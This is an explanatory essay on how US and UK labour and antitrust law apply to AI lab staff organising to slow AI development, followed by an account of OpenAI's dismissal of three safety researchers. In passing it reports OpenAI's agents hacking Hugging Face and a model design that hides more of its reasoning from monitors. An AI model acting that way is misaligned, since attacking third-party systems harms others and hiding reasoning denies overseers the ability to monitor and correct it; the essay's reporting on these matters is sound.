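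Some strikes of this kind are illegal. The Act forbids secondary boycotts, in which a union pressures one business to stop dealing with another. Google supplies computing power to Anthropic, so a staff organisation that called a strike at Google to end that supply would probably break this rule. A political motive would not make the strike legal. In 1980 American dockworkers refused to handle Soviet cargo in protest against the invasion of Afghanistan, and the Supreme Court later ruled that this was an unlawful secondary boycott.

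Calling the group a research council wouldn't avoid the ban, because the U.S. Congress defined a labour organisation broadly enough to include any employee committee that deals with an employer, even partly, over working conditions. The same definition limits sympathetic labs, since Section 8 forbids an employer to run or fund such an organisation. Executives who want a staff group to make their promises more believable therefore can't simply set one up and pay for it.

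### How much protection is worth in 2026

The National Labor Relations Board can decide cases again, but it isn't particularly favourable to employees. It couldn't decide cases for about a year after President Trump removed one of its members in January 2025. It regained the three members it needed on 7 January 2026, with a backlog of hundreds of cases, according to Bloomberg Government's *NLRB Faces Hefty Case Backlog as New Members Formally Join Board* (2026). Since August it has had three Republican members and one Democrat. The law firm Troutman (2026) notes that a Supreme Court ruling this year requires officials who exercise executive power to be removable by the president, which makes the members' independence doubtful.

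Employees who believe a lab has punished them can file a charge with a regional office without paying for a lawyer. The board's General Counsel, Crystal Carey, then decides whether to prosecute, and nobody can review her decision if she declines. The Legal 500's *New NLRB Initiatives Signal Shifting Enforcement Priorities Under GC Carey* (2026) lists several decisions from the Biden years that she wants to challenge. One restricts workplace rules that could discourage joint action, and another severance agreements that require employees to give up their rights under the Act. Both remain binding until the board replaces them. The 2023 ruling on concerted activity isn't on the list, but Carey has said the list is incomplete.

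She also wants to revisit a 2022 decision that allows employees to recover all direct and foreseeable financial losses from an employer's violation. The decision could matter for people whose wealth is in unvested shares. The usual remedy is reinstatement with back pay, minus whatever the employee has earned elsewhere, and the board can't fine the company to deter another violation.

Delay makes this remedy less useful. The Baltimore machinists waited more than three years and four months from their walkout to the Supreme Court's decision. If the researcher from the earlier example lost her job and waited as long, she would miss the vesting of about $3.4 million of her $4 million in unvested equity, assuming it vested evenly over four years. She might recover some or all of this if she won, but she would have to argue about the value of the shares and live without them in the meantime. If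 she resigned voluntarily, or if the board found that her protest was unprotected, labour law wouldn't restore the shares.

A researcher on an H-1B visa can't wait that long, because she has only sixty days after losing her job to find another sponsor, or less if her authorised stay ends sooner. Joining a strike doesn't by itself breach the terms of her visa, but the company could still dismiss her afterwards. Even if she won her case, she might receive no back pay for any period when she couldn't legally work in the United States.

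Advocates also claim that legal protection matters little for AI researchers because companies can hardly replace them. This is fairly convincing for a well-known pretraining engineer who is a US citizen, has already sold shares, and would probably be hired by another lab within days, but much less so for a junior safety tester with a visa and no vested equity. When a large group stops work, the company can also dismiss only the few people it can most easily spare and see whether the others return.

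A group could reduce this risk by letting the people with least to lose take the lead. Citizens with savings could sign the first letter, while visa holders helped in less visible ways. But the most financially secure employees might be supervisors, whom the Act doesn't protect, so the organisers would need to check the leaders' roles.

### Secrets and reports of serious risks

Labour law allows employees to discuss their pay and working conditions, but not to publish a model's design or share it with friends at a rival lab. A company can dismiss and sue someone who reveals trade secrets, and in serious cases the government can prosecute. Federal law makes an exception for people who tell a lawyer or a government official in confidence, solely to report or investigate a suspected breach of the law, but the exception doesn't cover a leak to a newspaper.

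California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects lab employees who report danger if they are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, their own managers or certain colleagues with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the law's safety requirements or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

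The largest developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and give the person who reported a problem monthly updates. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. This helps the employee considerably, because only the company knows why it dismissed her.

SB 53 fills a gap in the rules on concerted activity by protecting a risk assessor who reports alone. But it doesn't cover most capabilities researchers, who must rely on California's general whistleblower law if they report a suspected violation. Neither law gives staff a general right to stop work because they think a model is too dangerous. SB 53 is more useful for getting evidence to officials who could intervene.

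### Google DeepMind in London

UK law, rather than US law, governs an ordinary strike by Google DeepMind's London staff. It protects a union that calls a strike from being sued only if the union acts in connection with a trade dispute and follows rules on ballots and notice. The Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992 defines a trade dispute as one between workers and their own employer that relates wholly or mainly to certain subjects, including terms and conditions of employment, physical working conditions, dismissals, and how work is divided between employees.

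A demand that Google sell no AI to armed forces might not qualify as a trade dispute, but a demand that no employee be required to work on military projects is more likely to. The English courts discussed this distinction in 1977, when a union threatened to stop the BBC from broadcasting the FA Cup final to apartheid South Africa. The Court of Appeal decided this wasn't a trade dispute, but Lord Denning suggested it could have become one if the staff had asked for a contract term excusing them from such broadcasts. The House of Lords later warned that a union couldn't turn an unrelated dispute into a trade dispute just by asking for its demand to be written into a contract.

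DeepMind staff who wanted to slow research would face the same difficulty. They could ask for the right to decline work on automated AI research, with no effect on their pay or promotion, and argue that this concerned their job duties. A strike to make OpenAI or Anthropic slow down would fall outside the definition, because the staff wouldn't be in dispute with their own employer.

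## Antitrust law and agreements among staff of rival labs

Employees who coordinate with staff at a rival lab also have to consider antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Fear of the same law is reportedly one reason the companies haven't agreed among themselves to slow down. Astral Codex Ten suggests that staff could make the deal instead, because negotiations between unions get less antitrust scrutiny than those between companies. That is true of ordinary pay disputes, but much less certain for a deal to slow research.

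### Why companies fear a joint slowdown

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. A few kinds of agreement are illegal per se, meaning that courts condemn them without considering any justification. An agreement between rivals to produce less is a standard example, because it usually leaves customers with higher prices or worse products. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) points out that a coordinated pause takes the same form, since competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

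A lab that pauses alone doesn't break section 1 of the Sherman Act, because there is no agreement. The legal risk grows as labs commit themselves to one another. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposed that when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer should stop work on it and other developers should stop work on similar models. Felstead thinks this would raise little concern if each lab decided for itself under public pressure, but that a formal agreement might be illegal per se. Instead, the labs could each sign a separate contract with the same auditor, whose tests would trigger the pause. He considers that easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still hold back another company's products. Verification and penalties for cheating would make a pause more likely to hold, but they would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement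 existed.

Safety may not be a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), an association had banned its members from bidding against one another on price, and argued that price competition would lead to dangerous engineering. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead accepts that a court might be more lenient about an agreement meant to prevent a catastrophic risk from AI, but a lab could spend years litigating the question.

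Federal officials have said that labs can cooperate on safety under existing law, but have been wary of an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said in September 2026 that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both regulation and an exemption. He was giving his personal opinion, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, offered to meet labs with concerns and alluded to a 2014 policy that lets companies share technical information about cyber threats. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that this policy doesn't necessarily resolve whether labs may coordinate release dates or the pace of development.

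The government also lacks current guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The two agencies withdrew the old ones in December 2024 and began collecting views on new ones in February 2026, according to *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities for Competitor Collaborations* (2026). Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption for AI safety, but several wanted guidance. One, citing the engineers' case, objected to letting agencies weigh safety against harm to competition at all.

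On 18 September, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (a newer name for xAI). They claim that the companies made an illegal deal, largely on 12 September, when Dario Amodei published his essay on slowing down and the leaders of the other three publicly agreed with him. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs don't object to each company slowing down individually. The claim may fail, because publicly agreeing with a rival's essay falls well short of signing a contract. But the case was still going in mid-November, when a judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from it, according to *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026).

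Critics suspect the companies of exaggerating the antitrust risk. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse. Amodei had asked for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations, while OpenAI's chief lobbyist saw no need for a waiver just to talk about safety. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by October, AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. The fear of antitrust liability seems well founded for a binding pause, but it is a poor reason for labs not to warn one another about a dangerous flaw.

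### What the labour exemption protects

A strike is also an agreement to withhold something from a market, and in the early twentieth century employers used the Sherman Act against unions. Congress responded with the Clayton Act of 1914. Section 6 declares that human labour "is not a commodity", and section 20 protects acts such as jointly stopping work in a dispute over terms of employment. After courts read these sections narrowly, Congress passed the Norris-LaGuardia Act of 1932, which stops federal courts from issuing most injunctions in labour disputes. It defines a labour dispute as almost any controversy over terms or conditions of employment.

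The Supreme Court read the two laws together in *United States v. Hutcheson* (1941). A carpenters' union had called a strike and boycott against the brewer Anheuser-Busch for giving certain work to machinists from another union. The government prosecuted the carpenters' leaders under the Sherman Act and lost. The court held that a union is exempt as long as it acts in its own interest and doesn't combine with "non-labor groups", and that judges should not consider whether its aims are wise or selfish.

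Lab staff probably wouldn't need a recognised union to use the exemption. In *New Negro Alliance* (1938), the court applied the Norris-LaGuardia Act to a civic group that wasn't a union and whose members didn't work at the grocery chain they picketed to make it hire Black workers. More recent arguments have concerned independent contractors. The FTC (2025) issued a statement extending the exemption to gig workers who organise over pay and conditions. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) objects to the statement's timing, days before a change of president, and the Federalist Society's *Parting Shots* argues that it contradicts about a century of case law. The statement isn't binding, but most lab researchers are employees and so don't need it.

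As with the National Labor Relations Act, the difficulty for staff is that a demand to slow AI may not concern working conditions. *Jacksonville Bulk Terminals* (1982) would give them some help. In that case, dockworkers had refused to handle Soviet cargo, and the Supreme Court held that their political motive didn't take the stoppage outside the Norris-LaGuardia Act, because the union and the employer also disagreed about whether their contract allowed it. But the case concerned injunctions and didn't decide whether a political strike is exempt from antitrust law.

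Unvested equity adds a complication that the carpenters didn't face. A researcher who owns several million dollars of shares could profit if her company's rivals agreed to compete less, so a plaintiff might argue that she had acted partly as an owner and that the staff group was not purely a labour group. No court appears to have considered this argument for AI staff, and it would be weaker if the stoppage was likely to reduce the value of her shares.

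### How a union loses the exemption

In *Allen Bradley* (1945), an electrical workers' union in New York City had made agreements with local contractors and manufacturers. The contractors bought equipment only from manufacturers that employed the union's members, and those manufacturers sold in the city only to contractors that also employed them. Together they shut out equipment from elsewhere and raised prices. The union got more work and better pay, which are ordinary union aims, but the Supreme Court held that it had lost its antitrust exemption by combining with businesses to control the market.

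In *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965), a small coal company claimed that the miners' union had agreed with large companies to impose the same wage scale on smaller ones, whether or not they could afford it. The court held that a union may decide on its own to demand the same wages from every employer, but it loses its antitrust exemption if it agrees with one group of employers to impose those wages on others.

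OpenAI's staff could therefore decide independently to demand the same safety terms from every employer. They would face much greater antitrust risk if they promised OpenAI's management that they would get those terms imposed on Anthropic, but management might want that promise before agreeing to slow down.

### Petitions and political boycotts

People don't break antitrust law by asking the government for a law that would reduce competition. In *Noerr* (1961), railways had campaigned for laws that would hurt the trucking industry, and the Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act didn't forbid the campaign. *Pennington* extended the rule to a union and coal companies that had lobbied officials together. The rule, known as the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, doesn't cover a sham, such as a series of baseless complaints meant only to burden a competitor.

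A boycott puts direct pressure on people, but the First Amendment protects some political boycotts. In 1966 Black residents of Claiborne County, Mississippi, began boycotting white merchants to demand racial equality. The merchants sued for their losses. In *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), the Supreme Court held that the nonviolent boycott was protected and that the merchants could recover only losses caused by violence.

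In *Superior Court Trial Lawyers* (1990), the court refused to extend this protection to about 100 private lawyers who regularly defended poor people in Washington, D.C. The lawyers had stopped accepting new cases until the city raised their fees. They argued that low fees harmed their clients, which may well have been true, but they were also seeking more money for themselves. The court found the boycott illegal per se. Their goal of changing the city's law did not protect them, because they had restricted their own services to force the change.

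Asking for something for themselves as employees strengthens the staff's claim to the labour exemption but weakens their political boycott defence, which is strongest when they gain nothing. A group that demanded both a pause and guaranteed pay might hope to use both arguments, but a court could decide that the pause wasn't a working condition and that the pay made the boycott economic rather than political.

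### A joint petition

Settled law allows staff from rival labs to jointly ask the government to slow AI development. Pacing the Frontier is even easier to defend because it asked only for help in developing the means to do so. The Noerr-Pennington doctrine, which protects petitions to the government, does not cover a letter addressed to companies, such as We Will Not Be Divided. But that letter's signers promised nothing that would restrain trade, so a plaintiff would struggle to show an illegal agreement.

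A lawful petition can still be cited in a lawsuit against someone other than its signers. The subscribers' complaint cites a July statement signed by high-ranking lab employees, evidently Pacing the Frontier, as a sign that the companies had begun coordinating months before Amodei's essay. In *Pennington*, the court said that a judge may admit evidence of lobbying if it helps show the purpose of another agreement. Lawyers could therefore argue over how much weight the signatures deserve, especially those of executives who could commit their companies. But the subscribers sued four companies, and a suit against an ordinary employee for signing would very probably fail.

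### A conditional pledge across labs

Any lab employee may lawfully resign alone. But the signers of the May 2026 pledge couldn't plausibly deny that they had an agreement, because each would stop work only if enough others did.

Signers of a pledge to slow AI development could argue that section 1 of the Sherman Act doesn't cover their agreement. In *Apex Hosiery* (1940), strikers occupied a stocking factory and stopped its shipments, and the Supreme Court held that they hadn't violated the Act because they weren't trying to control the market for stockings. The pledge differs because its purpose is to slow the development of the product itself. Signers who sought nothing for themselves could also rely on *Claiborne Hardware*. In 1980 a federal appeals court held that the Sherman Act didn't apply to a women's organisation that kept conventions out of states that had not ratified the Equal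 Rights Amendment.

A plaintiff would reply that the Mississippi boycotters were customers demanding rights the constitution already promised, whereas lab researchers would be withholding their services. The Supreme Court also rejected a First Amendment defence for the dockworkers' boycott of Soviet cargo, though that case arose under labour law. The outcome is hard to predict, and no court appears to have decided a similar enough case.

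The Justice Department, the FTC and state attorneys general could sue. A lab whose research had stopped could also sue, since anyone whose business or property suffers from an antitrust violation can claim three times the loss plus legal fees. Subscribers could try, but they buy from the labs, so a court might decide that the researchers' pledge had harmed them too indirectly.

### A deal between two staff groups

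Two unions may support each other's disputes because both are labour groups, so the claim that union negotiations get less scrutiny is correct here. If OpenAI's and Anthropic's staff groups both wanted severance pay for workers replaced by AI, they could probably agree on a common demand and each strike against their own employer.

Their deal on looped transformers would be harder to defend, because they would be agreeing on what kind of product two competitors may build. Each company could hold back without fear of its rival, and a plaintiff could argue that this ends competition over model design. The auditor version of a coordinated pause has a similar weakness, because a restriction on one lab depends on what happens at the other.

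The groups' best argument would again be that reviewing a looped model is a working condition. The argument would be stronger if each group decided separately and refused only the review work, though that would weaken the promise between them. The two companies, their customers and government enforcers could all have reason to sue.

Astral Codex Ten adds that officially recognised unions have more exemptions and might get both companies to negotiate. The law protects many terms that employers and unions reach through collective bargaining, including some that several employers adopt together. In *Brown v. Pro Football* (1996), the Supreme Court let football clubs jointly set the pay of reserve players after talks with the players' union broke down. This protection mainly covers pay, hours and working conditions, so it would probably apply to the workload of safety reviewers but not to the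 design of a model.

### A deal that executives encourage

In a hypothetical case, an OpenAI executive tells a staff leader that he would gladly drop the looped transformer if Anthropic did too. She phones her counterpart at Anthropic, who gets the same assurance from an executive there, and both groups then announce that they would strike. The staff have carried messages between two competitors, so the companies could be liable just as if their executives had spoken directly. Under the reasoning in *Allen Bradley*, the staff groups would probably lose any antitrust exemption.

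The case would be different if each executive gave in to a strike threat without knowing or caring what the other company would do. Most real cases would fall in between. An executive might praise the staff group at a meeting, let it use company rooms, or decline to say whether he minded. Astral Codex Ten concedes that the legality of its example could depend on how much it looked like "a nod-and-wink deal". Plaintiffs would look for private messages to settle that question.

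This is the riskiest of the four arrangements, for executives as well as staff. Subscribers and state attorneys general could sue the companies directly for agreeing to restrict output. Violating the Sherman Act can also lead to up to ten years in prison. Company lawyers would probably mention this risk, but a criminal case over a safety pause seems unlikely because prosecutors seek prison sentences mainly for price fixing and similar schemes.

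### Do slow courts make the risk acceptable?

Astral Codex Ten would welcome even borderline-legal deals, arguing that a court case might take longer than developing AGI, the publicity would help, and any penalties would probably be weak. Damages would be hard to calculate, because a subscriber would have to show how much better a model would have been without the deal. People who expect a catastrophe within a few years may also reasonably give little weight to a court judgment that might not come until 2032.

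But a lawsuit can do harm long before the judgment. Plaintiffs can demand private messages and the names of people who took part. A staff group with secret members has more to lose from this than the signers of a successful pledge, whose names are already public. Members could ask the judge to keep their names confidential. The Supreme Court protected the NAACP's membership list from the state of Alabama in 1958, but members couldn't count on the same result in a commercial case.

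A court could issue an injunction against a coordinated stoppage within weeks, unless the Norris-LaGuardia Act prevented it. Employees striking over working conditions would be more likely to have the Act's protection, and so to keep the stoppage going while the case continued, than employees striking purely to slow AI.

To take invented figures, suppose a million subscribers pay $20 a month, and a court finds that a six-month stoppage made their subscriptions worth 10% less. They lost $12 million, which antitrust law triples to $36 million. Divided among 300 signers, that is $120,000 each, but the plaintiffs could collect the whole sum from whichever defendants had the most money. Plaintiffs would usually prefer to sue the companies, but researchers who have sold several million dollars of shares would be much more attractive defendants than most strikers.

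A slow case can be expensive for the workers who are sued. After a hatmakers' union organised a boycott in 1902, a hat company sued individual members in Danbury, Connecticut, and had their homes and bank accounts frozen. The case ended in 1917 with a settlement of about $234,000. Congress has since protected union members from liability for illegal acts they didn't take part in or approve, but people who sign a pledge to stop work have plainly taken part.

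A group could reduce the uncertainty by asking the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed plan. Woodward offered to meet "anybody at any of the frontier labs", which taken literally includes employees. The group would have to disclose its plan, and a state attorney general or a subscriber could still sue even if the letter was favourable.

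## Effects on trust, hiring and influence inside the labs

A staff group could act legally and still lose the goodwill of the managers it wants to persuade. Safety researchers often influence decisions informally. For example, a research lead might mention a new design over lunch, hear from a safety researcher that it has a problem, and change the plan before anyone has written it down. No law or contract guarantees these conversations, and one objection to collective action is that a strike threat would end them.

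### From pressure to lost influence

If safety staff threaten to stop work unless their lab delays a model, managers who used to see them as colleagues with useful doubts may start to see them as opponents in a negotiation. Managers would then have a reason to share less with them, since even a launch date could help the group time its strike. They might also restrict access to design documents and hire fewer people who seem likely to join a strike. The remaining safety staff would hear about decisions too late to change them easily.

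This is a plausible story, but each step needs its own evidence, and most of the signs could have other causes.

| Claimed effect | What would show it | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Managers see safety staff as opponents | Internal messages that discuss them as a bargaining threat, or worse reviews after they join a group | Personal quarrels or real misconduct |
| Managers share less with them | Safety staff lose access soon after making a demand, while other staff keep theirs | A leak, or fear of spies and rivals |
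| The lab hires fewer safety-minded people | It rejects known activists but accepts equally qualified applicants | A smaller budget or fewer applicants |
| Remaining safety staff lose influence | Managers follow less of their advice than before | The advice has become more expensive to follow |

No lab has published data on these effects. Most of the evidence comes from individual disputes, and the most prominent recent one is at OpenAI.

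### How OpenAI came to dismiss three safety researchers

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang at the start of October 2026. None of them had threatened to stop work. The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal investigation, which Hindustan Times reprinted as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

Before joining OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni led a 2025 paper arguing that developers should preserve the readable reasoning that models write before they answer. Wang and leaders from several labs were co-authors. In the summer of 2026, Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid designs that would hide more of this reasoning. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI chat channel with two dozen members, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

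By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal, which he says he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He says he also sent Greenblatt a copy without company secrets, after OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt.

Meanwhile, OpenAI had agreed to let METR, the non-profit evaluator, investigate how OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the investigation, and METR brought in Greenblatt to help analyse the logs. Korbak says he wrote to Greenblatt on OpenAI's chat system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

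On 1 September The Information reported that GPT-6 Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Within weeks OpenAI was investigating a leak. Its security team called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. The investigators found that some of the researchers had set their Signal messages to him to disappear. About a week later, OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* gives the date as 1 October. Greenblatt and the three researchers deny leaking anything to The Information.

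### Two accounts of the reason

On 8 October the researchers published a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. They wrote that they had "acted in line with OpenAI's mission and within the working norms of the time", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They said board members and top executives had known about their outside contacts. They urged OpenAI to preserve the ability to monitor its models, let its safety researchers talk openly with people elsewhere in the field, and keep its promise to bring in outside auditors. They also asked for clear rules on working with outside safety organisations.

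Korbak had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. "I believe that was why I was fired," he wrote in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers, cites ‘significant breach of trust’* (2026). Balesni believed OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). He later sounded less certain, saying he partly wished it had just been a badly run investigation by paranoid, sleep-deprived people, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

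OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October that the investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". In their note, printed in full in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, they denied that the company had ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns and praised the three researchers for their willingness to challenge ideas. KJZZ reports that OpenAI told NPR each of the three had violated its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

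OpenAI has not said publicly what information the researchers mishandled, who received it or which rules they broke. The partial explanations are hard to reconcile. Korbak says communicating with METR was his job, and that how he did it was the only reason OpenAI gave him for his dismissal. He says OpenAI gave this reason only orally. But when OpenAI described a pattern of misconduct to Fortune, it did not connect the dismissals with METR, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

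Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked nearly a year earlier. She also says she opened a sensitive message by mistake in September and reported it at once. OpenAI's spokeswoman told the Journal the access itself was not the problem, but the Journal didn't report what was. The spokeswoman also said OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals.

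A company might stay vague because its case is weak, or because it wants to protect trade secrets, its former employees' privacy or its position in a future lawsuit. Mowshowitz accepts that OpenAI might have good reasons for its silence, but he notes that most outsiders who commented believed the researchers, largely because of the company's record. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that OpenAI had dismissed two other safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024 over alleged leaks. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. That dispute may justify some suspicion, but it can't establish what happened in 2026.

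### Inquiries and outside evaluators

On 29 October twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Sam Altman about the dismissals. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal. They also asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and to reply by 13 November. Unlike a subpoena, the letter could not compel OpenAI to reply.

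California sued OpenAI in mid-November. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the company's internal culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. His statement concerned the Hugging Face attack and dozens of other incidents, not the dismissals. But the lawsuit gives the state a chance to demand internal documents, which could show how managers talked about safety staff.

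The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR, but it did not. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the company's first embedded assessors. They can examine some unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems.

However, the terms look narrower than the "employee-like access" Altman promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo's staff, the staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees at all and none could read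 the company's internal chat. OpenAI replied that assessors may ask to speak to other employees, that no industry standard exists yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so, according to Apollo's statement in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Employees can therefore raise concerns with an outsider, but often not privately. Wang had said in October that staff might be too afraid to tell the auditors what was happening.

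These limits resemble the restricted access that the objection predicts, but they may have causes other than fear of organised staff. Before the dismissals, during the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, Mia Glaese, had wanted to keep outsiders away from the company's intellectual property. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes principles, published by OpenAI on 22 September, that already gave the company time to fix problems before assessors published them. The company also had reason to worry about spies, since police had recently arrested a man for allegedly bugging its meeting rooms.

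Under its October agreement with METR, Anthropic gave METR's staff office space and access to internal tools. It also told its own employees to share information with them, except in categories such as model architectures that it thought likely to leak. So Anthropic kept its designs secret too, though it had not recently dismissed safety researchers. The main difference from OpenAI's programme is how freely evaluators can talk to ordinary staff.

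### What the dismissals say about organised pressure

If OpenAI's account is right, three people broke its information rules, and the case is weak evidence about how labs respond to pressure. If the researchers' account is right, OpenAI punished advocacy that had gone largely through board members, executives and approved contacts. That would weaken the objection, which assumes that safety staff can keep their influence as long as they avoid confrontation.

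But they had not been entirely quiet. Balesni had posted that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he was allowed to say so. All three had also worked on matters beyond their own company, including the July petition and the effort to get labs to keep their models' reasoning readable.

That cross-company work makes the case relevant to organisers. Staff groups at two labs trying to agree on limits to model design would have to discuss design with each other, perhaps through disappearing encrypted messages. The dismissals show that a lab investigating a leak may ask to see personal phones, and may hold the use of private channels against staff. Organisers would be wise to get written permission for any technical conversation, or to leave designs out of it.

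The case can't show how a lab would treat a large group, because dismissing three hundred engineers could stop a training run, while the loss of three safety researchers does little to slow capabilities work. A group could also have made its demands to management without discussing anything confidential, and the company would then not have had the reason it gave here.

Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. This is second-hand evidence from someone in a dispute with the company, but it is plausible. Mowshowitz noted that current employees had not commented publicly. They may have been afraid, accepted OpenAI's explanation, or followed legal advice. A better measure would be the number of safety concerns that staff reported internally before and after October. OpenAI presumably has these figures and could publish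 them.

Fear can also encourage people to organise. Wang urged employees to "take a stand now". Pamela Mishkin, who had announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, told people at the labs that it was "a great time to pace" and suggested a long lunch. There are no reports that anyone stopped work in response.

### When quiet persuasion worked, and when it didn't

Quiet persuasion has failed at OpenAI in some important cases. According to the House Democrats' letter, citing the New York Times, two employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives answered that they needed quick testing to meet their release dates.

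OpenAI had promised 20% of its computing power to its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people. But when Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024, he said it had been "struggling for compute" and that he had long disagreed with the leadership about priorities. OpenAI then closed the team. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counted eight people known for their safety concerns who had recently left.

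Those departures could support the objection, since many of the people who shared the board's worries left within six months of its failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023. But that attempt came from the board, not from organised staff. Leike's complaint also suggests that the safety team had been losing arguments for some time, so the failed dismissal may have revealed the team's weakness more than it caused it.

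OpenAI's safety leaders kept changing afterwards. In July 2024, the company moved Aleksander Mądry out of his role as head of its Preparedness team, which studied catastrophic risks. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that his successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had left the post by the following spring to become an intern on a healthcare project. OpenAI said it had put a committee in charge of safety governance and spread the remaining work across several teams. Safety staff can evidently lose a powerful advocate in an ordinary reorganisation, even if they have not confronted anyone.

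The METR investigation was a partial success for private persuasion. Korbak argued inside OpenAI that METR would not get enough access, and the company eventually allowed a limited inquiry. The report revealed the scale of the attack and helped set off the public alarm in September. Jacob Coxon, who read it while working at Anthropic, called it "a bit of a 'holy s—' moment" and resigned days later. However, Greenblatt had called publicly for an investigation, so the inquiry can't be credited to private persuasion alone.

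The campaign to keep models' reasoning readable is harder to judge. Pachocki said publicly in September that he feared an industry-wide race towards models that nobody could monitor, and OpenAI's research leaders later agreed that the whole industry, including OpenAI, would have to commit to preventing this. Balesni's proposal may have influenced them. But OpenAI leaders had already put their names to the 2025 paper, and agreeing in principle is much easier than promising to abandon a profitable design.

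Public cases probably make quiet persuasion look less effective than it is, because outsiders hear about its failures more often than its successes. A researcher who talks a manager out of a bad experiment has no reason to tell a journalist, while one who fails may eventually resign and publicly explain why.

### Spending influence

Supporters of collective action can accept that pressure somewhat reduces goodwill toward safety staff and still think it worthwhile, because a researcher who never risks annoying her managers gets only the changes they were already willing to make.

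Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safety team quietly wins ten small changes a year, each worth 1. It could make a public demand with a 25% chance of success, but doing so would halve the number of small changes it wins for three years, a loss of 15. The demand is worth making only if success would be worth more than 60, or six years of small changes. A binding limit on automated research might be worth that much, but a better briefing on new models wouldn't be.

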